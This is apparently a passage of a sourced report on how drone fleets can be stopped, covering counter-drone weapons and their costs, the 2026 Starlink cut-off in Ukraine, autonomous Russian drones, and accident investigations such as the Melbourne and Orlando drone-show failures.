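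The trials will also measure cost. Unmanned Airspace's *British soldiers take down drone swarm with radio wave weapon* gives an estimate of 10 pence per shot for the British demonstrator. Ross told reporters that he distrusts such figures on their own, and gave the example of a $6 million system. If it brought down 100 drones in its working life, it would have cost $60,000 per drone downed, before crews and repairs.

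### Lasers, guns and interceptor drones

A laser has to stay on the same spot on a drone long enough to burn through it. Philip Perconti of the defence contractor Leonardo DRS told Scoles that small drones are hard to hit because they move fast and can cross the laser's field of view. GAO, the US government's audit office, says that fog and storms reduce a beam's range and quality.

Time is a greater problem against a swarm. Suppose a laser reaches 2 kilometres and needs five seconds to find, aim at and burn each drone. A swarm flying straight towards it at 15 metres per second is within range for 133 seconds, long enough to stop 26 drones. If the swarm has 100 drones, the other 74 arrive. A second laser would double the number stopped if the two never aimed at the same drone.

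Lasers have at least worked outside a test range. Lopez (2026), in *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future*, reports that US forces on the Mexican border used one in August 2026 to stop three drones that they believed were linked to drug cartels. One laser can easily stop three drones, and Lopez gives no indication that these drones coordinated with one another.

Guns, rockets and interceptor drones don't depend on the target's electronics, so shielding and autonomy give no protection against them. Their limits are supply and accuracy. If each interceptor hits 80% of the time and the defender sends two at every drone in a swarm of 100, four drones get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 100 is under 2%. Sending four interceptors at each drone raises that chance to 85%, but the defender then needs 400.

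CNAS wants the US military to buy large stocks of cheap interceptors and more guns, which are available now. But Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* quotes CNAS's warning that American forces would probably still struggle against autonomous swarms without microwave weapons and AI to speed up their defences. Pettyjohn told Breaking Defense that her solution is to thin out the swarm with other weapons and use microwaves on the drones that get close.

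### Covering a city

That plan suits a base or a power station, because drones attacking it have to come within range of the weapon. Stopping a fleet anywhere over a city is much harder. The British weapon has a range of 1 kilometre, so each one covers a circle of 3.14 square kilometres. To cover a city of 100 square kilometres, slightly smaller than Paris, without gaps, the circles have to overlap. In the most efficient layout, a honeycomb, each weapon accounts for about 2.6*R*² of the city, where *R* is its range.

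| Range | Fewest weapons for 100 km² | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 154 | Half the British figure, for example because buildings are in the way |
| 1 km | 39 | The British trials |
| 2 km | 10 | Leonidas, according to BGR |
| 3 km | 5 | The Chinese manufacturer Norinco's claim for its Hurricane 3000 |

The two longer ranges come from BGR's *China Is Coming For Drones Like A Hurricane With This Microwave Weapon*. All the totals are minimums, because they ignore the edges of the city and assume that each weapon works perfectly out to its full range. Against drones flying at 500 metres, a weapon with a range of 1 kilometre covers a smaller circle on the ground, so the city needs 52 weapons instead of 39.

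Buildings make the first row of the table more plausible than it looks. *Army Directed Energy Weapons, and More from CRS* (Federation of American Scientists, 2018) cites congressional researchers who listed the need for a direct line of sight among the basic limits of lasers and microwaves. Placing the weapons on rooftops would give them a clear line to more of the sky, but nearby towers would still block their line to the streets behind.

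At $6 million each, 39 weapons would cost $234 million, not counting radars and crews. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* estimates that a full layered defence for one typical military base costs about $74 million, plus at least $5 million a year. Each base needs its own equipment, so protecting 100 bases would cost 100 times as much. Defense Daily's *CBO Says Upfront Costs To Protect Military Installations From Drones* puts the cheapest of the office's five options at $1.2 million per base.

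If the city owns only one weapon, its usefulness depends on when it is used. Suppose 100 drones gather directly above the weapon and then scatter, spreading evenly over a circle whose radius grows by 15 metres every second. After one minute, all 100 are still within 1 kilometre of the weapon. After two minutes about 31 are, and after five minutes only five. A truck carrying the weapon through traffic at 30 kilometres per hour could not catch up with drones flying at 54 kilometres per hour.

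Scattering ends the swarm's coordination but leaves nearly all of the drones in the air, each able to finish a task it already has. After five minutes they are spread over 64 square kilometres, and with radios that reach 200 metres, each has an average of 0.2 neighbours in range. Their mesh network breaks up long before then. Small quadcopters would run out of battery within half an hour, possibly before the defender could bring in enough weapons to stop them.

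No weapon described here could stop all the drones at once except a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a far larger area. Interceptor drones are better suited to a scattered fleet because they can chase individual drones, if radar or cameras can find each one among the buildings.

### Harm on the ground

Most of these methods are hard kills, so the drones come down wherever their momentum carries them. Epirus says it dropped a single drone inside a safe zone chosen beforehand, but does not claim to have done the same with the 49 drones.

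The danger from falling drones depends mainly on what they carry. Suppose 100 drones fall at random on a city with 20,000 people per square kilometre, one in ten of them outdoors. If each wreck endangers 2 square metres, the 100 wrecks will hit an average of 0.4 people outdoors. If each drone carries a warhead that explodes on landing and endangers everyone within 5 metres, about 16 people outdoors are in danger. Shooting down an armed swarm over a city may still be better than letting it attack, but shooting it down before it arrives is safer.

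Missed bullets and failed warheads are also dangerous where they land. Scanlon notes that lasers and microwaves avoid this problem because they leave no unexploded ammunition of their own. But a microwave pulse that burns out a drone's circuits could also damage other unprotected electronics in the beam, including, as Centrum.cz points out, the defender's own equipment. In a city, it could also damage hospital machines, cars and lift controls on upper floors. Epirus' *Leonidas Family Product Brief* (2024) calls the weapon safe for people and says that software can keep the beam out of chosen zones. Both are a seller's claims, and none of the accounts of the trials reports measurements of the effects on nearby electronics.

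Defenders can also pick the wrong target. Scoles reports that in February 2026 US Customs and Border Protection fired a laser near Fort Bliss in Texas at what may have been a party balloon. The agency had not coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration, which closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. Two weeks later, the US military used a laser elsewhere in Texas to shoot down a drone that it considered a threat but that belonged to Customs and Border Protection.

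## What happened in Ukraine when drones lost their link or had none

In February 2026 SpaceX disconnected the Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using in Ukraine. These terminals are dishes that connect to the company's satellite internet service, and some were mounted on attack drones. The cut-off works as a natural experiment because it removed one data link along the whole front within days without damaging the drones.

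Russia has no official access to Starlink. Its forces bought terminals through third countries and activated them in other people's names, according to The Insider's *No connection*. In late 2025 the Russian drone unit Rubikon began fitting the terminals to the Molniya-2, a cheap fixed-wing drone made partly of plywood and foam. With extra engines and batteries, these drones could hit targets 20 to 80 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines, according to *Left in the dark*. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reports that a larger drone, the BM-35, first flew with Starlink on 15 January 2026 and could then reach targets up to 500 kilometres away. Live video let a distant operator steer a drone after a moving lorry, which a drone that only follows a stored route cannot chase.

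### A speed limit and a list

On 27 January, Russian drones hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Two days later, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, reported that his team had contacted SpaceX (Lapaiev, 2026, *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use*). The drones may not have used Starlink. The Institute for the Study of War notes that Serhiy Beskrestnov, an electronic-warfare expert who advised Fedorov, thought they had probably used a mesh network.

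SpaceX first set a speed limit above which a terminal lost its connection. Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser* reports that users saw warnings about excessive speed the day before Beskrestnov confirmed the measure. Ukrainska Pravda's *SpaceX implements countermeasures against use of Starlink on Russian UAVs* (2026) reported his confirmation on 31 January, so the limit probably began on the 30th. He did not give the threshold, which DroneXL (2026) puts at about 75 to 90 kilometres per hour, Lapaiev at 75 and The Insider at 90.

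The limit was a crude way to tell a drone from a dish in a trench. Russian bloggers give the BM-35 a speed of 150 to 200 kilometres per hour, and a fixed-wing drone cannot slow down as much as it likes. The lift from its wings is

*L* = ½*ρv*²*SC*

where *ρ* is the density of air, *v* the airspeed, *S* the wing area and *C* a coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and angle. Slowing from 150 to 75 kilometres per hour cuts the lift to a quarter unless *C* rises fourfold, which few wings can manage. The limit did not affect the slower Russian reconnaissance drones, which fly at 40 to 60 kilometres per hour. It did affect some Ukrainian units, and Beskrestnov apologised to them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*.

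SpaceX then switched to a list of approved terminals, which Fedorov announced on 2 February. Any terminal in Ukraine not on the list would lose service, even if it stood still. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *How to complete Starlink verification* says the first version covered terminals whose owners had applied by 23:59 on 3 February. According to DroneXL, Russian channels reported mass failures from the evening of 4 February. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, from the Polish research institute OSW, dates the cut-off to 5 February. The Institute for the Study of War dates the block to 1 February, apparently because it treats the speed limit and the list as one measure.

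Ukraine's Cabinet of Ministers adopted the resolution that created the list, and the defence ministry carried it out with SpaceX, according to the ministry's *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*. The government could decide who belonged on the list, but it depended on SpaceX to disconnect everyone else. Neither had to contact the Russian drones or their operators.

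A list of approved terminals works like renewed permission, because a terminal stops working unless someone has authorised it. Ukraine only had to identify its own terminals for the list. To block only the Russian terminals without one, SpaceX would have had to find them among about 200,000 in the country, roughly half of which had not come through official channels.

Some Ukrainian soldiers lost their connection too. Beskrestnov said they had not promptly registered privately bought terminals. The ministry told users to allow up to 48 hours, and they could not check whether a terminal was on the list. UNN's *Starlink terminals on the whitelist are working* reports that the list was updated once a day. Some soldiers had resisted earlier attempts to register their equipment because they feared losing it. Beskrestnov said the cut-off caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems overall, though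 he was defending his own ministry's measure. A blocked terminal worked again once it was on the list.

### Did the cut-off change the fighting?

*Ukraine Is Suddenly on the Offensive, With Help From Elon Musk*, a Wall Street Journal report by Nikolaienko, Lovett and Matviichuk, links the cut-off to Ukraine's largest territorial gains at home in more than two years. The Insider cites daily figures from Ukraine's General Staff that seem to support a large effect. The table lists these figures alongside the two measures.

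| Date in 2026 | Starlink measure | Combat engagements per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Speed limit | 338 |
| 2–3 February | Speed limit | No more than 200 |
| 4–5 February | The list takes effect | No more than 200 |
| 6–8 February | The list | No more than 200 |

The fall came on 2 February, at least two days before the list took effect, so the list cannot have caused it. The speed limit is also a poor explanation, because it was already in force on 1 February, when there were 338 engagements, and it did not affect the stationary terminals that ground troops used. The Insider also reports that Russian attacks averaged about 180 a day over January and February. The 1 February count was 88% above that average, so a return to normal would have produced the same fall without any cut-off.

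The territorial gains are also hard to attribute to the Starlink shutdown, and estimates of their size differ. The Insider gives one estimate of more than 200 square kilometres retaken in less than a week, based on data from the Institute for the Study of War, and a more conservative one of 49. The Ukrainian mapping project DeepState marked the areas as a grey zone, not as liberated, according to The Moscow Times' *1 month in how has Starlink shutdown impacted Russia's war effort* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky said the southern operation had begun a month before the Starlink decision (Kyiv Post). Trench Art reports that Ukraine had concentrated some of its best-equipped assault units in the south-east late the previous year. Russia also disrupted its own communications on 10 February, when its internet censor slowed Telegram, a messaging app Russian soldiers used at the front (Carnegie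 Endowment (2026)).

Russian forces lost Starlink along the whole front, but OSW reports that in the same days they advanced towards Sloviansk, captured the town of Shakhove and took more of Kostiantynivka. These gains are another reason to doubt that losing the link was decisive by itself. The loss may still have helped Ukraine where its troops were ready to attack.

The evidence for an effect on drones is stronger. The Insider found that Rubikon had posted no videos of strikes deep in the Ukrainian rear since the start of February, and Ukrainian soldiers noticed that Molniya drones had stopped attacking supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region. More cautiously, the Institute for the Study of War observed that Rubikon kept posting strikes after 4 February but no longer gave their exact locations, and inferred that the cut-off was hurting the unit. Rubikon could have had other reasons to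 hide the locations.

Ukraine's Bureviy Brigade, which fights in the north-east, reported that artillery fire and drone attacks decreased on the day of the cut-off. Troop movements in the south do not easily explain this decrease. The brigade also played reporters dozens of intercepted messages in which Russian soldiers complained that they had lost their connection and images (Axel Springer Global Reporter Network's *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline*). However, the brigade chose which recordings to play.

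Most of this evidence comes from the two armies or their supporters. Beskrestnov called the cut-off a catastrophe for Russia, while a Russian deputy defence minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, said it had not affected the drone forces' work. Pro-war Russian bloggers are probably more reliable, because they had reason to play down the damage. Several described chaos, and one wrote that control of parts of the front had gone back to its 2022 level.

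### Drones that kept flying

On 7 February, two days after the cut-off, Russia attacked Ukraine's power system with 408 drones, including 250 Shaheds. From the evening of 3 February to the morning of 10 February it launched 1,399 drones, more than 200 a day. These are Ukrainian figures, reported by OSW. A power station does not move, so a drone can reach it using stored coordinates, without an operator. The cut-off hampered attacks on vehicles and trains much more than attacks on fixed targets.

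Ukraine's long-range strikes on Russian oil refineries never depended on Starlink, because Starlink does not work over Russian territory, as a charity's drone specialist explains in Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026).

Russia had other links. On 1 February, with the speed limit already in force, Shaheds hit a bus carrying miners near Pavlohrad and killed 12 people. Beskrestnov reported that these drones carried mesh modems, so an operator could still steer a Shahed that had lost its direct connection. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian expert who said the operators combined algorithms, some AI and manual control. The mesh needs many drones with modems in the air at once, while a Starlink drone could work alone.

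Some Russian drones used Ukraine's own mobile networks, with Ukrainian SIM cards. Russia has the same problem at home, and since 2025 its authorities have repeatedly switched off mobile internet across whole regions, citing Ukrainian drones. A shutdown can stop an operator from sending corrections to a drone, but the drone can still follow a stored route, and drones that don't use the mobile network are unaffected. Without a comparison of hits during shutdowns and at other times, for similar numbers of drones, it is unclear whether the shutdowns have protected anything.

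### How quickly Russia adapted

Beskrestnov reported on 9 February, four days after the cut-off, that Russia was sending large numbers of its own satellite terminals to the front and making more use of mesh networks for drones. The terminals connected to the Yamal and Express satellites. Yamal's satellites are geostationary, which adds delay, and its dishes are large. In a review quoted by The Insider, troops complained that wind or snow knocked the dish out of alignment and that the actual connection was barely enough to send a message. Ukrainian soldiers could often identify a command post by its dish.

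Others tried to get back onto the list, which showed that someone had registered a terminal but not who was using it. Russians paid Ukrainians to register terminals in their own names, and Ukrainian officials said the families of prisoners of war were pressured to do the same. A Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. Ukrainian hackers responded with a fake registration service, which they said collected almost $6,000 and the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals.

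A Ukrainian drone commander told the BBC that Russia would need about six months to find an alternative to Starlink, according to Euromaidan Press' *SpaceX’s Starlink block is already disrupting Russia’s elite drone unit as predicted*. The Institute for the Study of War expected Russia to need at least half a year to recreate even some of the effects it had achieved with Starlink. Those six months ended in early August.

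The main candidate was Rassvet, a Russian network of low-orbit satellites. Russia launched satellites for it in March and July 2026. In October the network still provided a stable connection for only tens of minutes at a time, according to UNN's *Mysterious devices discovered on Russian "Molniya-2" drones*. A BM-35 would need two and a half hours or more to fly 500 kilometres, so such a connection could cover only part of the flight.

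In November Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia was already using Rassvet for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). Fakti.bg's *Satellite War* adds that Russia was using it to make drones more accurate and harder to jam, but that it did not yet cover Ukraine continuously. Russia wants 292 satellites in orbit by the end of 2027. The early estimates were therefore reasonable for a partial substitute, but nine months after the cut-off Russia still had no equivalent replacement.

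Ukrainian officials also say Russia began testing fully autonomous drones at Zaporizhzhia in May. Losing Starlink gave Russia a reason to build drones that need no link, although it was already flying its V2U drones by then.

### The same limit on Ukraine's drones

Ukraine had come to depend on satellite links for its own attacks. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that from the spring of 2026 its drones used them to hit moving targets dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front. The drones could exceed the speed limit because Ukraine's armed forces had exempt accounts with Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments and armed forces.

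On the night of 14 October, those accounts were limited too. A soldier in a Ukrainian drone battalion recalled that his unit first blamed the weather, because an ordinary Starlink terminal was still working. The unit realised what was happening in time to warn others not to launch. Elsewhere, crews lost drones worth millions of dollars (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026)).

Accounts differ on the speed at which drones lost their Starlink connection. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) gives a limit of 160 kilometres per hour on 14 October, 60 to 80 the next day, and a higher one the day after that. Militarnyi reports that connections failed at speeds from 72 to 161, depending on the drone and the unit. According to TechRadar's *No Starlink, no problem*, service reportedly returned on 24 October, but Zelensky later said that speed limits remained along the entire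 front. He said the limits made it harder to intercept jet-powered Shaheds, so losing the link weakened Ukraine's defence as well as its attacks.

Who gave the order is also disputed. Militarnyi says that SpaceX acted at the White House's request, and Meduza cites Western reports whose unnamed sources blame the Trump administration. Neither Musk nor the US government accepted responsibility. The specialist Militarnyi interviewed suspected political pressure but did not rule out a software fault. The Ukrainian government had asked for the restriction in February and could exempt its own forces then, but in October it could not restore the exemption by itself.

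### Six drones without antennas

On 6 July 2026 Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT*, which summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack, reports that the drone that killed them was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and each carried a small Nvidia Jetson Orin computer.

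Ukrainian experts found terrain images stored on the drone's computer, which it could compare with its camera's view to stay on course. They said its code also showed what kinds of targets it had been trained to recognise. In their reconstruction, an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and near the end of the flight it picked its own target there, such as a propane tank. The drone never reached the tanks because, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

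If that reconstruction is right, most ways of stopping a drone had nothing to act on.

| Way to stop the drones | What it depends on | At Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| Stop order or renewed permission | A receiver on the drone | No antenna to receive either |
| Jamming the data link | A link in use | No link |
| Disconnecting a satellite terminal or data centre | A drone that needs it in flight | The computing was on board |
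| Disrupting satellite navigation | A drone that relies on it | Stored images could keep it on course |
| Locating drones by their radio signals | Transmissions | None detected |
| Microwaves, guns and interceptor drones | Finding the drone and getting it in range | Still possible |

The crew that launched the drones could not call them back either, or correct a mistake in the target after take-off. Once launched, a drone would stop only if its own programming ended the flight, its battery ran out or something physically stopped it.

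Based on what investigators have reported, the six were probably separate drones with the same instructions rather than a swarm. Drones with the same route and launch time will fly together even if none of them detects the others. Because there were no radio signals, these six could not have exchanged positions by radio. They might have tracked one another with their cameras, as the V2U drones reportedly do, but Meduza's summary includes no evidence of it.

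That made them less capable than a swarm, because if a defender shot one down, the others could not have learned of the loss by radio and taken over its task. But the defender also had no network to break up and had to stop each drone individually. In the week of 3 to 10 February, Ukraine claimed to have neutralised 87% of Russian drones. If each of the six independently had an 87% chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping them all would be about 43%. The real chance may have been lower, because jamming may account for some of that 87% and would not have worked here.

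Ukrainian officials, officers and investigators supplied most of the evidence about the attack, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two Molniya drones for themselves and photographed the Nvidia computer in each, but neither drone was the one that killed the three civilians. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

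Wreckage can also be misleading. In October people found flat objects resembling satellite antennas on other Molniya-2 drones, with symbols like the logo of the company building Rassvet. Beskrestnov said they were not satellite terminals, because some had been bent under cable ties in a way that could ruin an ordinary antenna. He thought the drones probably flew autonomously and had no other means of communication.

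### Cables and the attack near Bakhmut

A drone can also have a human operator without using radio. Fibre-optic drones unroll a thin cable behind them that carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. A pilot who sees a child next to the target can still steer the drone away. A defender can cut the cable or physically stop the drone. Ukrainian crews have hung nets over roads as protection against these and other drones, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects battlefield air interdiction*. Even so, officials struggled to get aid to several towns because Russian drones, particularly fibre-optic ones, threatened every road into those towns.

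Russian crews also leave fibre-optic drones on the ground beside supply roads and activate them when a vehicle approaches. A drone on the ground uses little power, so the defender has to find and disable it rather than wait for its battery to run out.

Ukraine appears to have used drones that chose their own targets about two years before the attack on Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who argues for a treaty on such weapons, describes an attack near Bakhmut in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. He calls them a swarm, but gives no evidence that they shared information or adjusted to one another. According to the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, people chose the area and launched the drones, and AI then chose whom to attack within it. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said. But a manufacturer has an interest in making his weapon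 sound effective, and two known deaths do not show that the drones hit everything in the area.

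## Accident and outage reports from vehicles and fleets that had to be stopped

The owner of a machine that malfunctions in peacetime is much better placed to stop it than the Russian crew whose drones at Zaporizhzhia had no antennas. But accident investigators have found that some attempts to stop machines failed, some came too late and some caused damage themselves.

### An Army balloon without batteries

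On 28 October 2015 a US Army balloon broke away from Aberdeen Proving Ground. It belonged to JLENS, a programme that used large tethered balloons to carry radars for detecting cruise missiles. Engadget's *Army blimp went on a rampage due to lack of batteries* (2016) reports that a faulty pressure sensor kept the balloon's fans from starting, so the hull lost pressure and the balloon turned side-on to the wind. Fortune (2016) adds that the tail fins warped, which made the balloon less stable and strained the tether until it broke.

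The balloon had an automatic device that should have deflated it and brought it down within two miles. In the Los Angeles Times' *Missing batteries among issues that caused Army’s runaway blimp in 2015* (2016), a spokesman for NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, said the device did not deploy because it had no batteries. The balloon flew for hours, according to Fox News' *Army's runaway blimp flew for hours due to missing batteries*. It damaged power lines in Pennsylvania and came down in woods there.

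The tether also carried the balloon's electrical wiring, so the break that was supposed to trigger the device cut off its normal power. A stop mechanism should not depend on the part that has failed, and the designers met this requirement by specifying a backup battery. But nobody had installed it, and officials declined to say whose job that was.

The accident report that the U.S. Army (2017) released under freedom-of-information law describes a second set of batteries, three emergency units that powered the blowers keeping the balloon's hull inflated. The final pictures showed the blowers still running, so the balloon had emergency power to stay up, although it had none for coming down.

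The balloon's position was also harder to confirm because its transponder, which reports an aircraft's position to air traffic control, was off on the instructions of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). After first hitting the ground, the balloon kept moving down a wooded hollow until its own lines caught and held it. Crews could reach it only on foot until the second day.

DSIAC, a US defence information centre, reports that the investigators blamed a combination of design, human error and procedure. A simple ground test might have exposed the missing batteries. If a crew had switched off the tether's power, it would have found that the deflation device no longer worked.

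### A helicopter that flew the wrong way

The Navy's MQ-8B Fire Scout is an unmanned helicopter that weighs up to 1.4 tonnes. On 2 August 2010, operators lost contact with one about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland, according to FlightGlobal. It was supposed to return to base and land if it lost contact. Instead, it flew about 23 miles north-west at 2,000 feet and entered the restricted airspace around Washington.

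The operators regained control by switching to another ground station, and the helicopter landed safely. IEEE Spectrum, citing the New York Times, reports that this took about 30 minutes and that the authorities nearly sent fighter jets. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* puts it at about 20 minutes, citing CNN. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* found no reports of a conflict with crewed aircraft.

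The link and the lost-link behaviour therefore failed on the same flight. The Navy blamed a software fault, and The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) attributes the incident to a software error combined with an unfortunate action by a user. A calculation that treated a lost link and a failed return as independent could easily underestimate how often such flights happen.

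All Fire Scouts were likely to have the same fault, so the Navy grounded them. Flights were due to resume seven weeks later, on 20 September, from Yuma, Arizona, according to Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010). To stop the helicopters that had not taken off, the Navy only had to instruct their crews.

### A rocket that stayed in one piece

A stop device can also fire as intended without stopping the vehicle promptly. SpaceX's Starship rocket lost control on its first full flight, in April 2023. Its flight termination system used an onboard computer to set off explosive charges automatically if the rocket strayed too far from its planned path. SpaceX later reported that all the charges had fired as expected but that the rocket broke up only after an unexpected delay, which chief executive Elon Musk put at about 40 seconds.

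The vehicle had received and accepted the order, but for those 40 seconds the rocket tumbled while still largely intact. This system would have passed a test that checked only whether the charges went off. A drone would have the same problem if its parachute opened on command but was too small for its weight.

Breaking up a vehicle also leaves investigators with many objects to find instead of one. ProPublica's *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* describes how SpaceX used bystanders' videos, some from cruise ships, to count and track the debris after Starship exploded over the Caribbean on its seventh flight in 2025. Twenty-one aircraft appeared to turn suddenly to leave or avoid an emergency no-fly zone.

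### 500 drones over Melbourne harbour

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) is the most detailed official account of an attempt to stop a drone fleet. It covers a light show of 500 remotely piloted aircraft (RPA) over Victoria Harbour in Docklands, Melbourne, on 14 July 2023, in which 427 of them ended up in the water.

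Each drone in what the bureau calls a swarm followed its own timed route and did not adjust to the others. The drones at times flew about 1.5 metres apart, and none had sensors to avoid a collision. The pilot could order any or all of them to hover, land or return, and a hand controller had a kill switch that cut the motors. A geofence, a virtual boundary stored on each drone, sent a drone back if it strayed outside and shut off its motors if it stayed there.

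| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot orders the launch |
| 15 seconds after the first take-off | 45 drones report errors, and another 78 do so in the next 30 seconds |
| 18:31:11 | The fleet moves out over the water, as programmed |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders a hover, but has not selected any drones |
| 18:31:48 | A second hover order reaches every connected drone |
| 18:31:55 | The pilot notices a drone flying away, and the copilot then cuts its motors |
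| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground station loses contact with almost 400 drones |
| 18:40:11 | The last working drone lands |

The mistake with the first order lost five seconds. More seriously, the drones accepted the second order but could not carry it out. They were built for winds of up to 8 metres per second, and the wind rose to 18.5 as they moved into the show area. Drag increases roughly with the square of the wind speed, so to hold position they had to resist about five times as much drag as at 8 metres per second.

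A quadcopter resists wind by leaning into it. To stay at the same height while tilted at an angle *θ*, it needs a total thrust of

*T* = *mg* / cos *θ*

where *mg* is its weight. Some of the drones tilted by as much as 53 degrees, at which they needed about 1.7 times their weight in thrust. Their motors were already at full power, and they sank into the harbour. When the ground station lost them, most were still showing hover mode.

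The other fleet-wide orders were not much better. Return mode would probably have caused many collisions, so the operator reserved it for single drones or small groups. Landing mode would also have put the drones in the harbour, though more gently. The best chance to stop the fleet was probably in the 56 seconds between the launch order and the move over the water, when the drones were still above the launch site and the wind was only slightly over the limit.

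The ground station was displaying the wind speed in a corner of the screen, but neither pilot knew about this feature, which a software update had added. The software gave no alert when the wind passed the limit. The pilot told investigators that the show would probably have been stopped early if they had seen the reading. Most of the delay came before anyone gave an order to stop, whereas the six conditions for a halt start from that order.

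The emergency procedures also assumed that few drones would fail at a time. If a drone reported an autopilot failure, the pilot was to order it home, then fly it back by hand if that didn't work. The pilot had never seen more than one such failure at once. That night there were up to ten, among more than 400 drones reporting errors of some kind.

The show's safety zone was too small. The operator's rules required 70 metres between the edge of the flying area and the public for drones flying at a height of 122 metres, but the pilot's settings left 47 to 54 metres. The bureau calculated that drones flying at full show speed, with a tailwind of twice the limit, would have needed more than 100 metres. If the wind had been blowing towards a crowd, the same failure could have been much worse.

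Divers recovered only 236 of the drones. Investigators could still rule out a hijacking, because a recording of the ground station's screen showed only the pilot's orders and those the drones' own software had triggered. The operator has since added several points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue, and it now sends up a single drone to test the wind.

### The Orlando show

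On 21 December 2024, the pilot of a drone light show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, saw drones collide and decided not to stop the others. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a fleet of 500 drones weighing about 1 kilogram each. The crew removed two faulty drones before take-off but had not sent the fleet the file containing the final flight paths. Soon after launch, some drones crossed one another's paths and collided.

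One drone hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. It had been in the air for less than a minute and had climbed to about 42 metres, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), which summarises the board's final report. It reached up to 106 kilometres per hour before it crossed the geofence and was flying at about 72 kilometres per hour when it hit him.

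A free fall from 42 metres takes only about three seconds, so an order given after the drone began to fall would almost certainly have come too late. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) reports that the pilot had entered the show's centre and heading incorrectly, which moved the flight area 18 metres towards the spectators. The wrong heading also brought the geofence too close to the audience, so it didn't protect the boy either. A safety boundary positioned using the same settings as the show cannot protect people from a mistake in those settings.

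The fence also had a buffer of 5 metres instead of the company's new standard of 1, because the pilot had not updated the laptop. At 106 kilometres per hour, a drone covers the extra 4 metres in about a seventh of a second. The 18-metre shift mattered more, but a drone at that speed covers 18 metres in only 0.6 seconds, so spectators have to be protected mainly by distance.

The pilot lost control of 43 drones. Pausing the show would have taken several steps, and the remaining drones would then have needed safe routes home from wherever they had stopped. The pilot judged it safer to let them finish the show, and they landed without further incident.

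The pilot in Docklands, Melbourne, also let the fleet fly on after the first errors, with a much worse result. In Orlando, the drones collided because their paths crossed near the start, and the danger had largely passed once the surviving drones were clear of one another. In Melbourne, the drones were flying into stronger wind and the number of errors kept growing. Someone deciding whether to stop a fleet therefore needs to know whether the fault is spreading, and both pilots had about a minute or less to find out.

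The pilot in Orlando continued the show without knowing why the drones had collided, so the good landing does not prove that continuing was the right decision. If the missing file had affected later parts of the show, more drones could have fallen. The board blamed the accident on the pilot's failure to place the show's centre over the launch site, and the FAA suspended a remote pilot's licence because of the show. The company now requires two certified pilots, an independent check of the settings and larger safety zones.

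### Fleets that stop when a network fails

A fleet that depends on a shared network can stop when nobody wants it to. In 2025, a Starlink outage left US Navy drone boats adrift during a test. The deliberate cut-off in Ukraine a few months later similarly disconnected Russian drones from their operators. A boat that loses its link can at least float, which is reasonably safe in open water but less safe in a shipping lane or near a hostile coast. The Navy boats' operators could not choose when the outage happened.

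A stopped robotaxi can block a road, though it cannot fall as a drone can. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark and driverless Waymo cars stopped at junctions. Waymo later explained that its cars normally treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a confirmation request to staff at a remote centre. With so many lights out, the cars sent requests faster than staff could answer them.

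A small queue model shows how a cautious rule can paralyse part of a fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help every ten minutes on average, which makes 100 requests a minute, and the staff can answer 80. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send only 80 requests a minute. If *W* cars are waiting, that happens when

(1,000 − *W*) / 10 = 80, so *W* = 200

With these invented numbers, a fifth of the fleet would be standing in the road at any moment, although no car was broken. A drone swarm that needed an operator to approve each landing could get stuck in the same way, hovering while its batteries drained.

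Robotaxis belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan in 2026, some with passengers inside, and police blamed a system failure. The failure appears to have been in the service itself, whereas in San Francisco an outside event had disrupted cars that were otherwise working. In both cities, many cars stopped at about the same time, so the operator could not simply send a technician to each one.

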